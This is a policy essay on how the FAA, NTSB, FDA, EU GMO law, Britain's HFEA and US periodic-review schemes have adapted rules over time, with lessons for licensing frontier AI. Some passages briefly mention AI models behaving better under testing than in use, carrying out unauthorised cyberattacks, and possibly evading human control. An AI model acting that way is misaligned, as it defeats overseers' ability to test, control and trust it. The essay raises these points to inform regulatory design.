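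The FAA responded quickly to the first crash but repeated the mistake. Nine days after the crash, it issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to deal with the runaway trim motor but still relied on them to diagnose the fault in time. Changing a requirement quickly does little good if the regulator doesn't yet understand what went wrong. In an internal analysis in December 2018, the FAA estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a further fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later.

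The FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months while Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and limit how often it could act. Changing the general rules took longer. The agency's August 2024 rule on how manufacturers of large airliners should assess system safety included ideas that an advisory group had recommended in 2002.

AI developers also build new versions on top of old ones, so a licensing body would need its own changed-product rule, which would be harder to write than the FAA's. Engineers can often show that a new engine leaves the cabin doors unaffected, but a modest amount of further training can alter a model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to that training. The developer may therefore have little basis for claiming that old test results still hold. An AI regulator should be much less willing than the FAA to accept evidence about an earlier version, and should ask for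 new tests of the complete system.

### Rewriting the rules for small aircraft

The FAA replaced a large set of prescriptive rules for aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats. The old rules assumed that heavier planes were more complex and needed stricter standards, which became less true as manufacturers put advanced equipment into light planes. Certifying that equipment could also cost so much that owners kept flying planes without it.

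An FAA study recommended a new approach in 2009. A committee of officials and industry representatives worked out proposals, and in 2013 Congress ordered the agency to finish the new rules by December 2015. The FAA issued them a year late, and they took effect in August 2017, eight years after the study.

The rules on spins show the difference. Previously, most single-engine planes had to be able to recover from a one-turn spin within one further turn. The new rule requires that they not tend to go out of control by accident. Designers can now prevent spins instead of proving that a pilot could recover from one. Prevention is often more useful, because many spins begin too close to the ground for recovery.

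The rules leave the technical details to industry standards, but the FAA has to accept a standard before manufacturers can rely on it. In May 2018, nine months after the rules took effect, the FAA accepted the first large batch of 63 methods of showing compliance. Until then, manufacturers had to propose their own methods or adapt the old rules.

GAO reported in 2020 that the FAA still lacked good measures of whether the new approach was achieving its aims. The approach also left it unclear which rules applied to some new designs. Companies developing electric air taxis, which take off vertically and then fly on wings, at first expected to use the small-aeroplane rules. In May 2022, the FAA decided to treat the air taxis as a special class instead. It published draft criteria for one company, Joby, that November and final ones in March 2024. Joby could continue development in the meantime,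 but it didn't know exactly which requirements its aircraft would have to meet.

The FAA could adopt performance-based rules partly because it had decades of accident records showing what small planes had to do to be safe, such as avoid unintended spins. A frontier AI regulator that required a model not to "lose control" would have no such records and no agreed test for compliance.

### How crash investigations change the rules

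The NTSB works out why accidents happened, publishes its findings and recommends changes to the FAA, manufacturers, airlines and others, but it can't write rules. It is separate from the FAA, so it can criticise the officials who certified an aircraft, as it did over the 787's batteries. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, has to reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation the NTSB makes to it, and has to give public reasons if it refuses.

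The board reports that recipients have adopted about 80 percent of the more than 15,000 recommendations it has made since 1967. That is an impressive record for an agency that can only give advice. But the figure covers railways, ships, roads and pipelines as well as aircraft, and it counts a new checklist the same as a major regulation. It also doesn't show how long adoption took.

Regulators sometimes took many years to act on new knowledge. In July 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off the coast of New York, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel vapour had ignited in a nearly empty tank. That December, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) make the vapour in fuel tanks less likely to burn. The FAA dealt with possible sources of sparks sooner, but it didn't issue a general rule on the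 vapour itself until July 2008, and it gave airlines until late 2017 to modify existing aircraft. One difficulty was that engineers had to develop a way to pump nitrogen-rich air into the tanks with equipment light and cheap enough for airliners.

This kind of learning depends on visible accidents. An airliner crash is public within hours, and the wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records usually let investigators reconstruct what happened. The same design is still flying elsewhere, so the lesson remains useful even if the resulting rule takes years to adopt.

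Investigators of AI accidents could run an exact copy of the model many times and change one condition at a time, which nobody can do with a crashed aircraft. But this would only work if the developer had kept the model, its instructions and the records of what it did. Some harms would also be hard to notice. A person who used a model to plan an attack would hide it, and a model that gave thousands of people slightly worse medical advice might leave no single event to investigate.

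An AI investigation board would therefore need the power to demand records and look into near misses, since an AI failure may leave no visible wreckage. It would also have to work much faster than the NTSB, which often takes a year or more to investigate a major crash. By then the developer might have replaced the model, and the board would have to work out which findings still applied to the new one.

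## How have drug, medical-device and genetic licensing handled change?

Drug regulators have had to learn about products whose failures are hard to notice, as the failures of AI models sometimes may be. A plane crash is obvious, but when a drug slightly raises the risk of heart attacks, the patients it harms look like any other heart patients. Drug regulators also have long experience of approving a product early and asking for the rest of the evidence later.

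### What drug regulators learn after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. The company usually tests it first on a few healthy people and then on larger groups of patients, and the FDA judges the results. But these trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. (The upper limit, with 95 percent confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients.)

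After approval, the FDA collects reports of suspected side effects and searches health records for patterns. It can change the drug's label, order more studies or withdraw the drug. Congress gave it clear power to order new studies and label changes only in 2007. Before then, the FDA had spent more than a year negotiating with Merck over the wording of a warning for the painkiller Vioxx. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after some 20 million Americans had taken it, because a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

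Companies have often been slow to produce this later evidence. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

### Approval first, proof later

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to approve some drugs for serious diseases before anyone has shown that they help patients live longer or feel better. This accelerated approval can be based on a stand-in measure, such as whether a tumour shrinks. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check whether patients benefit.

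*Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) examined the confirmatory trials that the FDA required for drugs given accelerated approval between 2012 and mid-2021. Companies typically had 3.5 years to finish. Of the 100 trials completed or due by September 2021, 54 were late. Among cancer trials, 46 percent were late, compared with 15 of the 16 trials for other diseases.

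*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, gives a lower figure. It found 104 drug applications with unfinished trials, of which 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date. That count leaves out trials that finished late and includes many that were not yet due, so Deshmukh and colleagues' figure better shows how often companies miss their deadlines. The inspector general also estimated that Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the overdue drugs between 2018 and 2021.

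A company with a drug already on sale has little reason to hurry a trial that might end its sales. Patients may also refuse to join if they could receive a placebo instead of a drug their doctor can prescribe. Even a failed trial doesn't remove a drug automatically. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

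Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022, after the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm against the advice of its outside experts. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and companies must report progress every six months. Starting the trial early seems to speed up full approval. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that cancer drugs took an average of three years to win full approval if the trial had already begun, compared with 4.9 years if it hadn't. But companies may start trials sooner for drugs they expect to succeed, so the early start may not explain the whole difference.

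A stricter bill would have withdrawn an accelerated approval automatically after five years if the company had not confirmed the drug's benefit, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*. Congress did not adopt that provision, so an American accelerated approval continues until the FDA acts to end it.

The European Union uses the opposite default. Since 2006, its conditional approvals have lasted one year, and the company has to apply for renewal and report on the studies it still owes. The EU granted 30 of these approvals in the first ten years. By the end of that period, 11 had become ordinary approvals, 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons.

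Annual renewal requires officials to review the evidence, but they may still renew an approval when the evidence is weak. The EU conditionally approved Translarna, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, in 2014. Two further trials missed their main goals. Officials kept renewing the approval until the regulator's scientific committee advised against it in September 2023, and the European Commission didn't end it until March 2025. Patients had few alternatives, and it is harder to take away a drug that people believe is helping them than to refuse a new one.

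An AI licensing body could also approve a release on condition that the developer finish certain tests afterwards. It could not copy the drug deadlines, because a model may be obsolete in less than 3.5 years. The tests would have to be due within weeks, and permission to offer the model would have to lapse if the developer missed the deadline. This would work only for models that customers reach through the developer's servers.

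### Reopening the drug regime every five years

Drug companies pay fees that fund most of the FDA's work on their applications. Congress first authorised the fees in 1992, for five years at a time, and has renewed them six times. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate the fees and a letter of commitments. The letter sets goals for the agency, such as deciding on 90 percent of ordinary new-drug applications within ten months of accepting them for review.

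The FDA's current authority to collect prescription drug user fees expires in September 2027. It held the first public meeting on renewal in July 2025 (FDA's *PDUFA VIII*). Talks with the industry ended by May 2026, and in August the agency published a draft commitment letter for fiscal years 2028 to 2032 (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026)). Congress still has to pass the legislation. The process will have taken more than two years, so officials spend a good part of each five-year cycle preparing for the next one.

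Congress can't easily ignore the deadline, because the FDA would lose many of its reviewers without the fees. But only the power to charge fees expires. Drugs would still need FDA approval before sale, so missing the deadline would slow approvals without letting untested drugs onto the market.

Legislators also use the renewal to pass other changes. The 2007 act that renewed the fees also gave the FDA new powers over drugs already on sale. In 2022, members of Congress attached reforms of accelerated approval to the fee bill, then removed them to meet the deadline and passed a version of them three months later.

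The weakness of this arrangement is that the companies help set the agenda. In the latest talks, the FDA wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that ran a drug's first human trials overseas. According to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026), the industry appeared to have turned this into a $2 million discount for testing in the United States. Patient and consumer groups attend separate meetings but don't provide the funding.

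The performance goals may also affect decisions. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before the FDA's deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data. An AI regulator that depended on renewable fees from a handful of developers would probably be under even more pressure, since each would provide a large share of its budget.

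### Approving changes in advance

Medical devices that contain AI raise a problem closer to the one frontier models raise, because manufacturers want to keep retraining them. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2019, the FDA proposed letting manufacturers describe some changes in advance. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) explains how it works for AI.

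The manufacturer submits the plan as part of its application for the device. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain the model later to reduce false alarms.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer specifies | For the patient monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it, how often it will happen and whether software will make it automatically | Retrain the model on data from more patients to reduce false alarms |
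| Modification protocol | How to collect data, retrain, test and release the update, with the pass marks fixed in advance | Show significantly fewer false alarms, with almost no loss in the share of real emergencies detected |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests will control the risks | A quieter monitor might miss emergencies, so the test measures missed cases too |

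The FDA reviews all of this before the device goes on sale. It must be satisfied that the device would remain safe and effective after each planned change, and its authorisation letter names the version of the plan. If it cannot resolve its doubts about the plan, it may authorise the device without the plan.

The FDA leaves the pass marks in its example blank, so suppose that the original monitor detects 90 percent of emergencies and that the plan allows a loss of at most 2 percentage points. The retrained model then has to detect at least 88 percent, with a margin for chance. The manufacturer tests it on n emergencies that it did not see in training. If it detects a share p of them, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval is approximately:

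p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the new model detects 905 of 1,000 emergencies, p is 90.5 percent and the lower end is about 88.7 percent, so it passes. If it detects 181 of 200, p is the same but the lower end is about 86.4 percent, so it fails. A smaller test requires a higher detection rate to pass, which limits the chance that a manufacturer gets an update through on a lucky result.

If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release the update without a new application. It updates the label, tells users and keeps records. Each update is compared with the original monitor, which prevents small losses from adding up. If each update could be 2 percentage points worse than the one before, five updates could reduce detection from 90 to 80 percent.

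Suppose instead that the manufacturer finds that the retrained model can predict an emergency before it begins. To advertise this, the company would need a new application, because the plan contains no test for predictions. It would also need one if it made a planned change but departed from the agreed test method in a way that could significantly affect safety. Selling a device after such a departure would generally be illegal. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application too.

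The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, all within the device's existing intended use. A frontier model has no comparable limit on its use, because people use the same model to write software, discuss their health and plan holidays. A licensing body could still approve a plan for routine updates, such as retraining a model to refuse more requests for help with weapons. The developer would have to repeat a fixed set of tests for dangerous abilities after each update and apply again if any result crossed an agreed threshold.

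In the prediction example, the monitor's manufacturer happened to notice the new ability and had a commercial reason to report it. A frontier developer might overlook a dangerous new ability or prefer not to report it. The plan would therefore need broad searches for new abilities as well as fixed tests, with outsiders running some of them.

Change plans were also slow to arrive. The FDA issued its final guidance more than five and a half years after its first discussion paper, although the industry wanted the plans and hardly anyone opposed them.

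### Where drug-style approval fits frontier AI

Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator can veto it based on the results. They argue that this has worked for drugs because officials can tell what the product is, who is making it and when it is being tested, and they know roughly which harms to look for. Researchers have long studied liver damage, for example, and have well-established ways to measure it.

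They find that frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. A drug is a particular molecule, but other companies can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. A failed drug usually does no harm in storage, but thieves could steal and use an unreleased model. Companies that deploy a model may also change its risks without knowing enough about it to test it properly.

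Testing is the hardest condition to meet. Drug regulators can use data from thousands of patients to estimate the chance of a known side effect, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI safety testing to the financial stress tests run before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices because the testers had not imagined one. A model might also behave better during tests than in use.

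Their argument predates the unauthorised cyberattacks that frontier models are now known to have carried out. It is weaker for harms like these, because regulators can count and study the attacks, and a developer can run the same model thousands of times on simulated networks, which gives it larger samples than most drug trials. The argument remains strong for dangers that have never occurred, such as a model evading human control for months.

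Supervision also takes people. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that officials receive hundreds of figures about each large bank every quarter. The federal centre that tests AI models has far fewer resources.

But they stress that none of this makes approval regulation impossible. The number of frontier developers may stay small, and cloud companies can see their large training runs. Drug companies also behave well in front of the FDA because their future profits depend on its next decision. This incentive could be even stronger for AI developers, because they would return to the regulator within months.

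The FDA acquired its powers gradually. A 1906 law let the government act against bad drugs only after they were on sale. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress required safety review before sale. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it also required proof of effectiveness. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators could similarly start with registration and reporting and learn from them. They acknowledge the difficulty that the worst AI harms might be hard to recover from.

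### Gene editing under a law from 2001

The EU's law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) was built around the techniques of its time. The 2001 law required a risk assessment and official approval before anyone could release or sell a GMO. It exempted older methods of causing mutations, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep any useful plants that result. About a decade later, scientists developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which can change a chosen piece of DNA.

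French farming and environmental groups argued that gene-edited plants needed approval, and in July 2018 the EU's highest court agreed. It held that the exemption from the GMO rules covered only methods with a long safety record, which gene editing lacked. A plant with one deliberate mutation therefore had to go through the full GMO procedure, while one with many random mutations from radiation did not. The ruling had a reasonable basis in the text of the law, and the court's caution about a new method was defensible. After the ruling, however, officials could not adjust the treatment of low-risk edited plants without new legislation.

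That took almost eight years. National governments asked the European Commission for a study in 2019, and the study reported in 2021 that the law did not suit some of the new techniques. The Commission proposed a replacement in July 2023. The European Parliament settled its position within seven months, but governments needed until March 2025 because they disagreed about patents and labelling, among other things. Parliament adopted the final text on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, almost exactly ten years after the court's ruling. Until then, edited plants remain under the old GMO rules.

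Under the new law, a plant's regulation depends on its final genetic make-up instead of how breeders made it (Osborne Clarke, 2026). Plants that could also have come from conventional breeding are exempt from most of the GMO rules, and others get a lighter risk assessment. Inf'OGM (2026), a French group critical of GMOs, objects that this deregulates the vast majority of the new plants. Some of the delay came from this real dispute over how much safety checking the plants needed.

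The reform may run into the same problem, because it covers only plants, and only those made by targeted mutation or by inserting genes that breeders could already have used. Gene-edited animals, and plants genetically modified in other ways, still fall under the 2001 law.

### Embryos in Britain

Britain has regulated another fast-moving part of genetics with fewer long delays. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. It also set up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses each fertility clinic and each research project. The act permits certain broad purposes, and the HFEA decides whether a particular proposal is necessary and acceptable.

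The act described an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", but the cloning method that produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 does not involve fertilisation. In November 2001, the High Court ruled that cloned human embryos fell outside the act. Within three weeks, Parliament banned placing them in a woman. In 2003, the country's highest court decided that the act had covered them all along, because Parliament had meant to regulate all embryos created outside the body.

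The British and European courts both ruled that an old law covered a new technique. The effects were very different because the British law gave a regulator discretion over each case, while the European law required every gene-edited plant to go through the same burdensome procedure.

Parliament updated the act in 2008. It widened the definition of an embryo and let ministers allow one further technique, mitochondrial donation, by regulation if both Houses agreed. The technique replaces faulty genetic material outside the cell's nucleus with a donor's so that a mother does not pass on certain serious diseases. It was not yet ready for patients. The HFEA organised several scientific reviews from 2011 onward, and Parliament approved the regulations in February 2015 after a free vote. The HFEA waited for a further review before licensing the first clinic in 2017, and it still had to approve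 treatment for each patient. By July 2025, doctors in Newcastle had reported eight babies born through the technique.

Research on gene editing needed no new law. In September 2015, the biologist Kathy Niakan applied to use CRISPR on embryos in her London laboratory. The HFEA approved the work in February 2016, on condition that an ethics committee also agreed. She was not allowed to implant the embryos.

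### Why some of these regimes changed sooner

The starting points in the table are not strictly comparable, but their differences are too small to explain the gap between the fastest and slowest cases.

| Change | Starting point | In effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene editing in one British embryo study | Application, September 2015 | February 2016 | 5 months |
| Stronger US rules on confirmatory trials | Aduhelm approval, June 2021 | December 2022 | 18 months |
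| Mitochondrial donation in Britain | First scientific review, early 2011 | October 2015 | Under 5 years |
| US change plans for AI devices | FDA discussion paper, April 2019 | Final guidance, December 2024 | 5 years, 8 months |
| EU rules for gene-edited plants | Court ruling, July 2018 | July 2028 | 10 years |

The British regulator could act in months because it was deciding on one project under a broad statute. The EU had to change the category, which required agreement among the Commission, the Parliament and most national governments. England had inherited the same GMO law. After leaving the EU, it passed its own act on edited plants in 2023 and opened the new system in November 2025, more than seven years after the ruling. The number of governments involved therefore explains only part of the delay.

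The UK Parliament debated the principle of mitochondrial donation in 2008 and gave ministers the power to permit it through regulations, so they did not need to reopen the whole act when the science was ready. AI legislators could do something similar for changes they can foresee, such as a switch from training computation to another measure, but this would be of little use for a technique that nobody had thought of.

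Change also depended on who wanted it. Companies pressed for change plans, scientists and patients pressed for the embryo research, and plant breeders pressed for the EU reform. The FDA gained stronger powers in 1938, 1962 and 2007 after patients were harmed, and in 2022 after a scandal over a drug approval. Wagner and colleagues found the same imbalance in American rules.

The HFEA's freedom also depended on limits it could not relax. The 1990 act banned keeping an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and the law still forbids placing an embryo with an edited nucleus in a woman. Members of Parliament who distrusted embryo research could accept a flexible regulator partly because these limits were fixed. An AI statute might win support in the same way, by banning a few things and leaving the rest to licences.

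Fixed limits can also become outdated. For decades the 14-day rule did not restrict scientists in practice, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long in the lab. In 2016, two research teams kept embryos alive to within a day or so of the limit, and in November 2024 the HFEA recommended extending it to 28 days, a change only Parliament can make.

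## Do scheduled reviews keep a regime up to date?

British law sets no date for reconsidering the 14-day limit on embryo research, so Parliament decides when to take it up. Other laws require periodic review, in which officials re-examine a rule on a fixed schedule. Bennear and Wiener (2021) note in *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* that every American president since the 1970s has wanted agencies to review their old rules, with limited results. A few schemes have done much better, mostly ones set up by Congress or by treaty to address a single problem.

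### Thirty-two attempts in the United States

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for American programmes that kept old rules in line with new knowledge. They started with a summary of what nearly 40 agencies did in 1992, when President George H. W. Bush gave them 90 days to examine all their rules. They found only 11 items in it worth pursuing. Lawyers and officials suggested 12 more, and nine government-wide measures brought the total to 32.

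The team first checked that each initiative had actually happened and had changed the substance of rules, rather than minor matters such as reporting requirements. More than half failed this check. Six of the failures were policy statements that promised a review every two, three or five years, and the team could not confirm that any agency had carried one out. It also could not confirm that the FAA had gone ahead with a plan to let the public nominate the agency's three worst rules.

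To count as what McCray and colleagues call planned adaptation, a programme had to commit in advance to re-examining its policy from scratch and systematically gather new evidence for that review. Several programmes met only half of this standard. The federal car-safety agency, for example, published a series of reports on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case where it had used one to adjust a rule. McCray and colleagues describe this as learning without changing. An agency can also change without learning, by rewriting or scrapping rules without seriously trying to find out what they achieved. The American limits on computer exports came close to this, since officials kept raising them but learned little about what buyers might do with the machines.

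Five programmes passed both tests.

| Programme | Who assesses the evidence | Who decides what to change |
|---|---|---|
| Air-quality standards | EPA scientists, with an outside committee checking their work | The head of the EPA |
| Aviation safety | The National Transportation Safety Board | The FAA |
| Drugs already on sale | The FDA's drug-safety staff | The FDA, mainly through the office that approves new drugs |
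| Human nutrition | Panels of the National Academies | Agencies that write food labels and dietary advice |
| Animal nutrition | Panels of the National Academies | State governments that regulate animal feed |

The count of five is rough, since McCray and colleagues found their cases informally and thought others might exist. They also considered the drug programme a weak example, and two of the five concern nutrition standards that other bodies apply. But they were looking for successes, and most of the cases that agencies and lawyers suggested turned out to be empty or incomplete.

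In air quality, aviation and drugs, the pressure for regular learning came from outside the agency. Congress added the air-quality reviews to a 1977 law as a last-minute detail. It made the accident-investigation board independent after cargo doors failed on some DC-10 airliners. Agencies had understandable reasons to avoid reviewing their own rules. Companies may not bother to comply with a rule that might soon disappear, and an agency that reverses itself can look weak. Some officials also said they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone revisit old ones.

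McCray and colleagues found no outside group that consistently campaigned for planned adaptation, although companies and their critics often fight new rules in court. They suggest that companies prefer a poor rule to a changing one, and that public-interest groups fear losing if they have to contest the same rule repeatedly. Frontier AI developers may value stability less than most companies because they replace their products so quickly, but their critics would still have to pay for experts and lawyers at every review.

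Even a willing reviewer needs steady funding. The National Academies updated its figures for human nutrition about every five years while the National Institutes of Health provided core funding. That funding ended in 1995, and since then the panels have had to find sponsors for each review.

### How the air-quality reviews work

McCray and colleagues think the air-quality programme is probably the most fully developed example of planned adaptation. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit six common pollutants, including ozone, lead and fine particles. Every five years the agency must complete a "thorough review" of the science and the limits, then revise them where appropriate. The limits must protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the EPA may not consider cost when it sets them.

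Bennear and Wiener describe the main steps:

1. The EPA publishes a plan that summarises earlier reviews and sets out the questions and the timetable for this one.
2. Its scientists assess the research that has appeared since the last review.
3. They estimate how much of the pollutant people breathe and what harm it does.
4. Staff set out the options that the evidence could support, including leaving the limit alone.
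5. The head of the EPA proposes a decision, takes public comments and issues a final rule.

A separate body, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, checks the plan, the science and the options. By law, its recommendations are due about a year before the EPA's own deadline, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The head of the EPA may reject them but must give reasons. Officials can therefore make an unpopular choice, but it is harder for them to use their own reading of the science to disguise it.

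The reviews have changed what the EPA measures as well as the limits it sets. In 1971 it limited the total weight of particles in the air. Research then showed that smaller particles did more harm, so in 1987 the agency switched to those under 10 micrometres across, and in 1997 it added a limit for those under 2.5. Other regulators have found this kind of change very difficult. But the first change took 16 years, and McCray and colleagues ask whether it would have come as readily without mandatory reviews but cannot answer the question.

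The schedule also encouraged people to produce the evidence. Congress gave the EPA considerably more money for particle research than the agency had requested, and the National Academies helped to plan a ten-year programme aimed at the coming reviews. A known review date gives researchers and their funders more reason to study a rule than they would have if everyone treated it as settled. The research was valuable because, by estimates that McCray and colleagues cite, controlling particles accounted for about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all US regulation.

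The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and won court orders. Part of the problem was that it pulled staff off other work each time a deadline approached. Between about 2006 and 2009, it moved to a standing group that follows the research continuously. Staff told Bennear and Wiener that this change had made the reviews more effective.

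### The state of the air-quality reviews in 2026

The latest dispute over soot shows how much a review can depend on who runs the agency. In December 2020, under the first Trump administration, the EPA completed a review and, with its scientific committee split, kept the annual limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Under President Biden, the agency decided in June 2021 to reconsider, and wrote a supplement covering newer studies. This time the whole committee agreed that 12 was too high, and most members favoured a limit between 8 and 10. The EPA chose 9 in March 2024.

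New research was only one reason the advice might have changed. Although the law separates the scientists from the decision, the head of the EPA makes the decision and also appoints the scientists on the committee. Biden's appointee had dismissed all its members in 2021 and chosen a new group, which the second Trump administration dismissed in January 2025.

In November 2025 the EPA asked the court to strike down its own rule. An agency spokeswoman said the rule would cost Americans hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars and was not based on a full review of the science (AP, 2026). The court refused in June 2026. It held that the EPA must conduct a thorough review only for its five-yearly reviews, and may revise a limit sooner by examining just the most relevant studies. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, stresses that this lets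 the EPA respond faster to new science. Officials could also use a narrower review to weaken a limit, as a lawyer at Bracewell (2026) pointed out, but they would still need reasons that could hold up in court.

This shorter route still took 33 months from the decision to reconsider to the final rule. If AI capabilities double every four months, they would double about eight times in that time.

A new limit also has much less effect until the EPA decides which areas exceed it, because states do not have to plan how to clean up the air in those areas before then. The agency missed its two-year deadline for these decisions. Jones (2026), in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, reports that another court has ordered the EPA to finish them by 6 February 2027. The Kentucky Attorney General and other challengers have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The limit of 9 remains in force,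 but the EPA told states in October that it did not think they should have to implement the limit.

The other five pollutants have had less attention. The table, based on Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* from April 2026, shows how long ago the EPA finished its last review of each health standard.

| Pollutant | Last review completed | Next review due |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 2011 | 2016 |
| Lead | 2016 | 2021 |
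| Nitrogen oxides | 2018 | 2023 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2019 | 2024 |
| Ozone | 2020 | 2025 |

Anyone can sue to make the EPA complete an overdue review, and environmental groups have often done so. But Jenner & Block found no such lawsuit over any of these five, because the groups expected a review under the present administration to go against them. A deadline enforced by lawsuits works only while someone who can sue wants the review.

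Congress might lengthen the review cycle from five years to ten. A House committee approved a package in January 2026 that would do so, according to Baker Botts' *House Committee Passes Significant Clean Air Act Amendments* (2026). The package would also let the EPA give some weight to whether states could realistically meet a limit.

### Broad duties to review old rules

The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 has achieved much less than the air-quality law, though it covers rules from the whole federal government rather than six pollutants. Agencies must review any rule with a significant economic impact on "a substantial number of small entities" within ten years of issuing it. They must consider whether the rule is still needed, what complaints people have made, and how far technology and economic conditions have changed. The act sets no date for a second review.

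Agencies have found it easy to do little under the act. GAO found that Congress had left "significant" and "substantial" so vague that agencies could exempt many of their rules. OSHA told Bennear and Wiener that, about 40 years after the act passed, it was still working through a backlog of first reviews and had not reviewed any rule a second time. Some officials at other agencies called the reviews a box-ticking exercise, and nobody Bennear and Wiener interviewed described the act as a major source of improvement.

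The reviews that OSHA did finish had some value. When it reviewed its rule on ethylene oxide, a toxic gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment, it found that manufacturers had built ventilation into newer machines, so users no longer needed expensive extra controls to meet the limit. But OSHA said such reviews had mostly affected its guidance and enforcement, and rarely led it to rewrite a rule.

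Britain's general duty has a shorter interval. Since 2015, a minister who makes regulations affecting business has normally had to include a promise to review them within five years and every five years after that, or explain why a review would be inappropriate. In these post-implementation reviews, departments assess whether the regulations met their aims, whether those aims still make sense and whether a lighter rule would do. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks their quality, has complained that departments fail to produce many that are due. When departments do complete a review, they often recommend leaving the rule as it is. That may be the right answer, but departments have an obvious reason to favour rules they wrote themselves.

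Bennear and Wiener studied what separates useful reviews from neglected ones. They examined American statutes and questioned staff at four agencies and the White House office that oversees regulation. *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*, their summary in The Regulatory Review, reports at least 20 statutes that require reviews at fixed intervals and at least 20 more that say only "periodically" or "from time to time". Agencies were more likely to carry out reviews that a statute required at a stated interval. One probable reason is that people can sometimes sue over a missed statutory deadline, while a presidential order depends on the White House to enforce it.

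The findings come from a few interviews with people describing their own agencies, so they are only suggestive. A statutory deadline also does little to guarantee that reviews happen on time. The EPA must review its standards for toxic air pollutants at least every eight years, but it took 14 years to revise its 1998 standard for pulp and paper mills. It issued a standard for landfills in 2003 and was not due to finish revising it until 2020.

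Fast-changing technology has not always led to faster reviews. Congress told the FCC to review its media-ownership rules every two years, then changed the interval to four in 2004. The commission did not complete the review due in 2018 until December 2023, after a court told it to act. Bennear and Wiener argue that the interval should be shorter where conditions change quickly, and longer where each review costs a lot or upsets people who rely on the rule. They found that statutes usually give no explanation for the intervals they set.

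### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause puts more pressure on reviewers by making a law, rule or agency expire on a set date unless someone renews it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and 35 other states had followed by 1981. Supporters hoped legislators would close agencies that existed mainly to protect the occupations they licensed.

States quickly lost enthusiasm for sunset laws. In *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990), the political scientist Richard Kearney reported that about a dozen states had repealed or suspended theirs. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time, lobbyists for the licensed occupations turned out in large numbers, and few important agencies closed.

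Texas kept its system, which dates from 1977, and gave it a permanent staff. Most state agencies come up for review about every 12 years. The staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission study whether Texas still needs each agency and how it could work better. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, then holds hearings and makes recommendations. An agency must wind down within a year unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it.

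Since then, legislators have abolished about 40 Texas agencies outright and merged or moved about 50 more. They renew most of the rest, usually with changes. The sunset date has been most useful in these renewals, because a bill to renew an agency has to pass, and reforms that would struggle to get a vote of their own can pass with it. The renewal of the FDA's fees works in much the same way.

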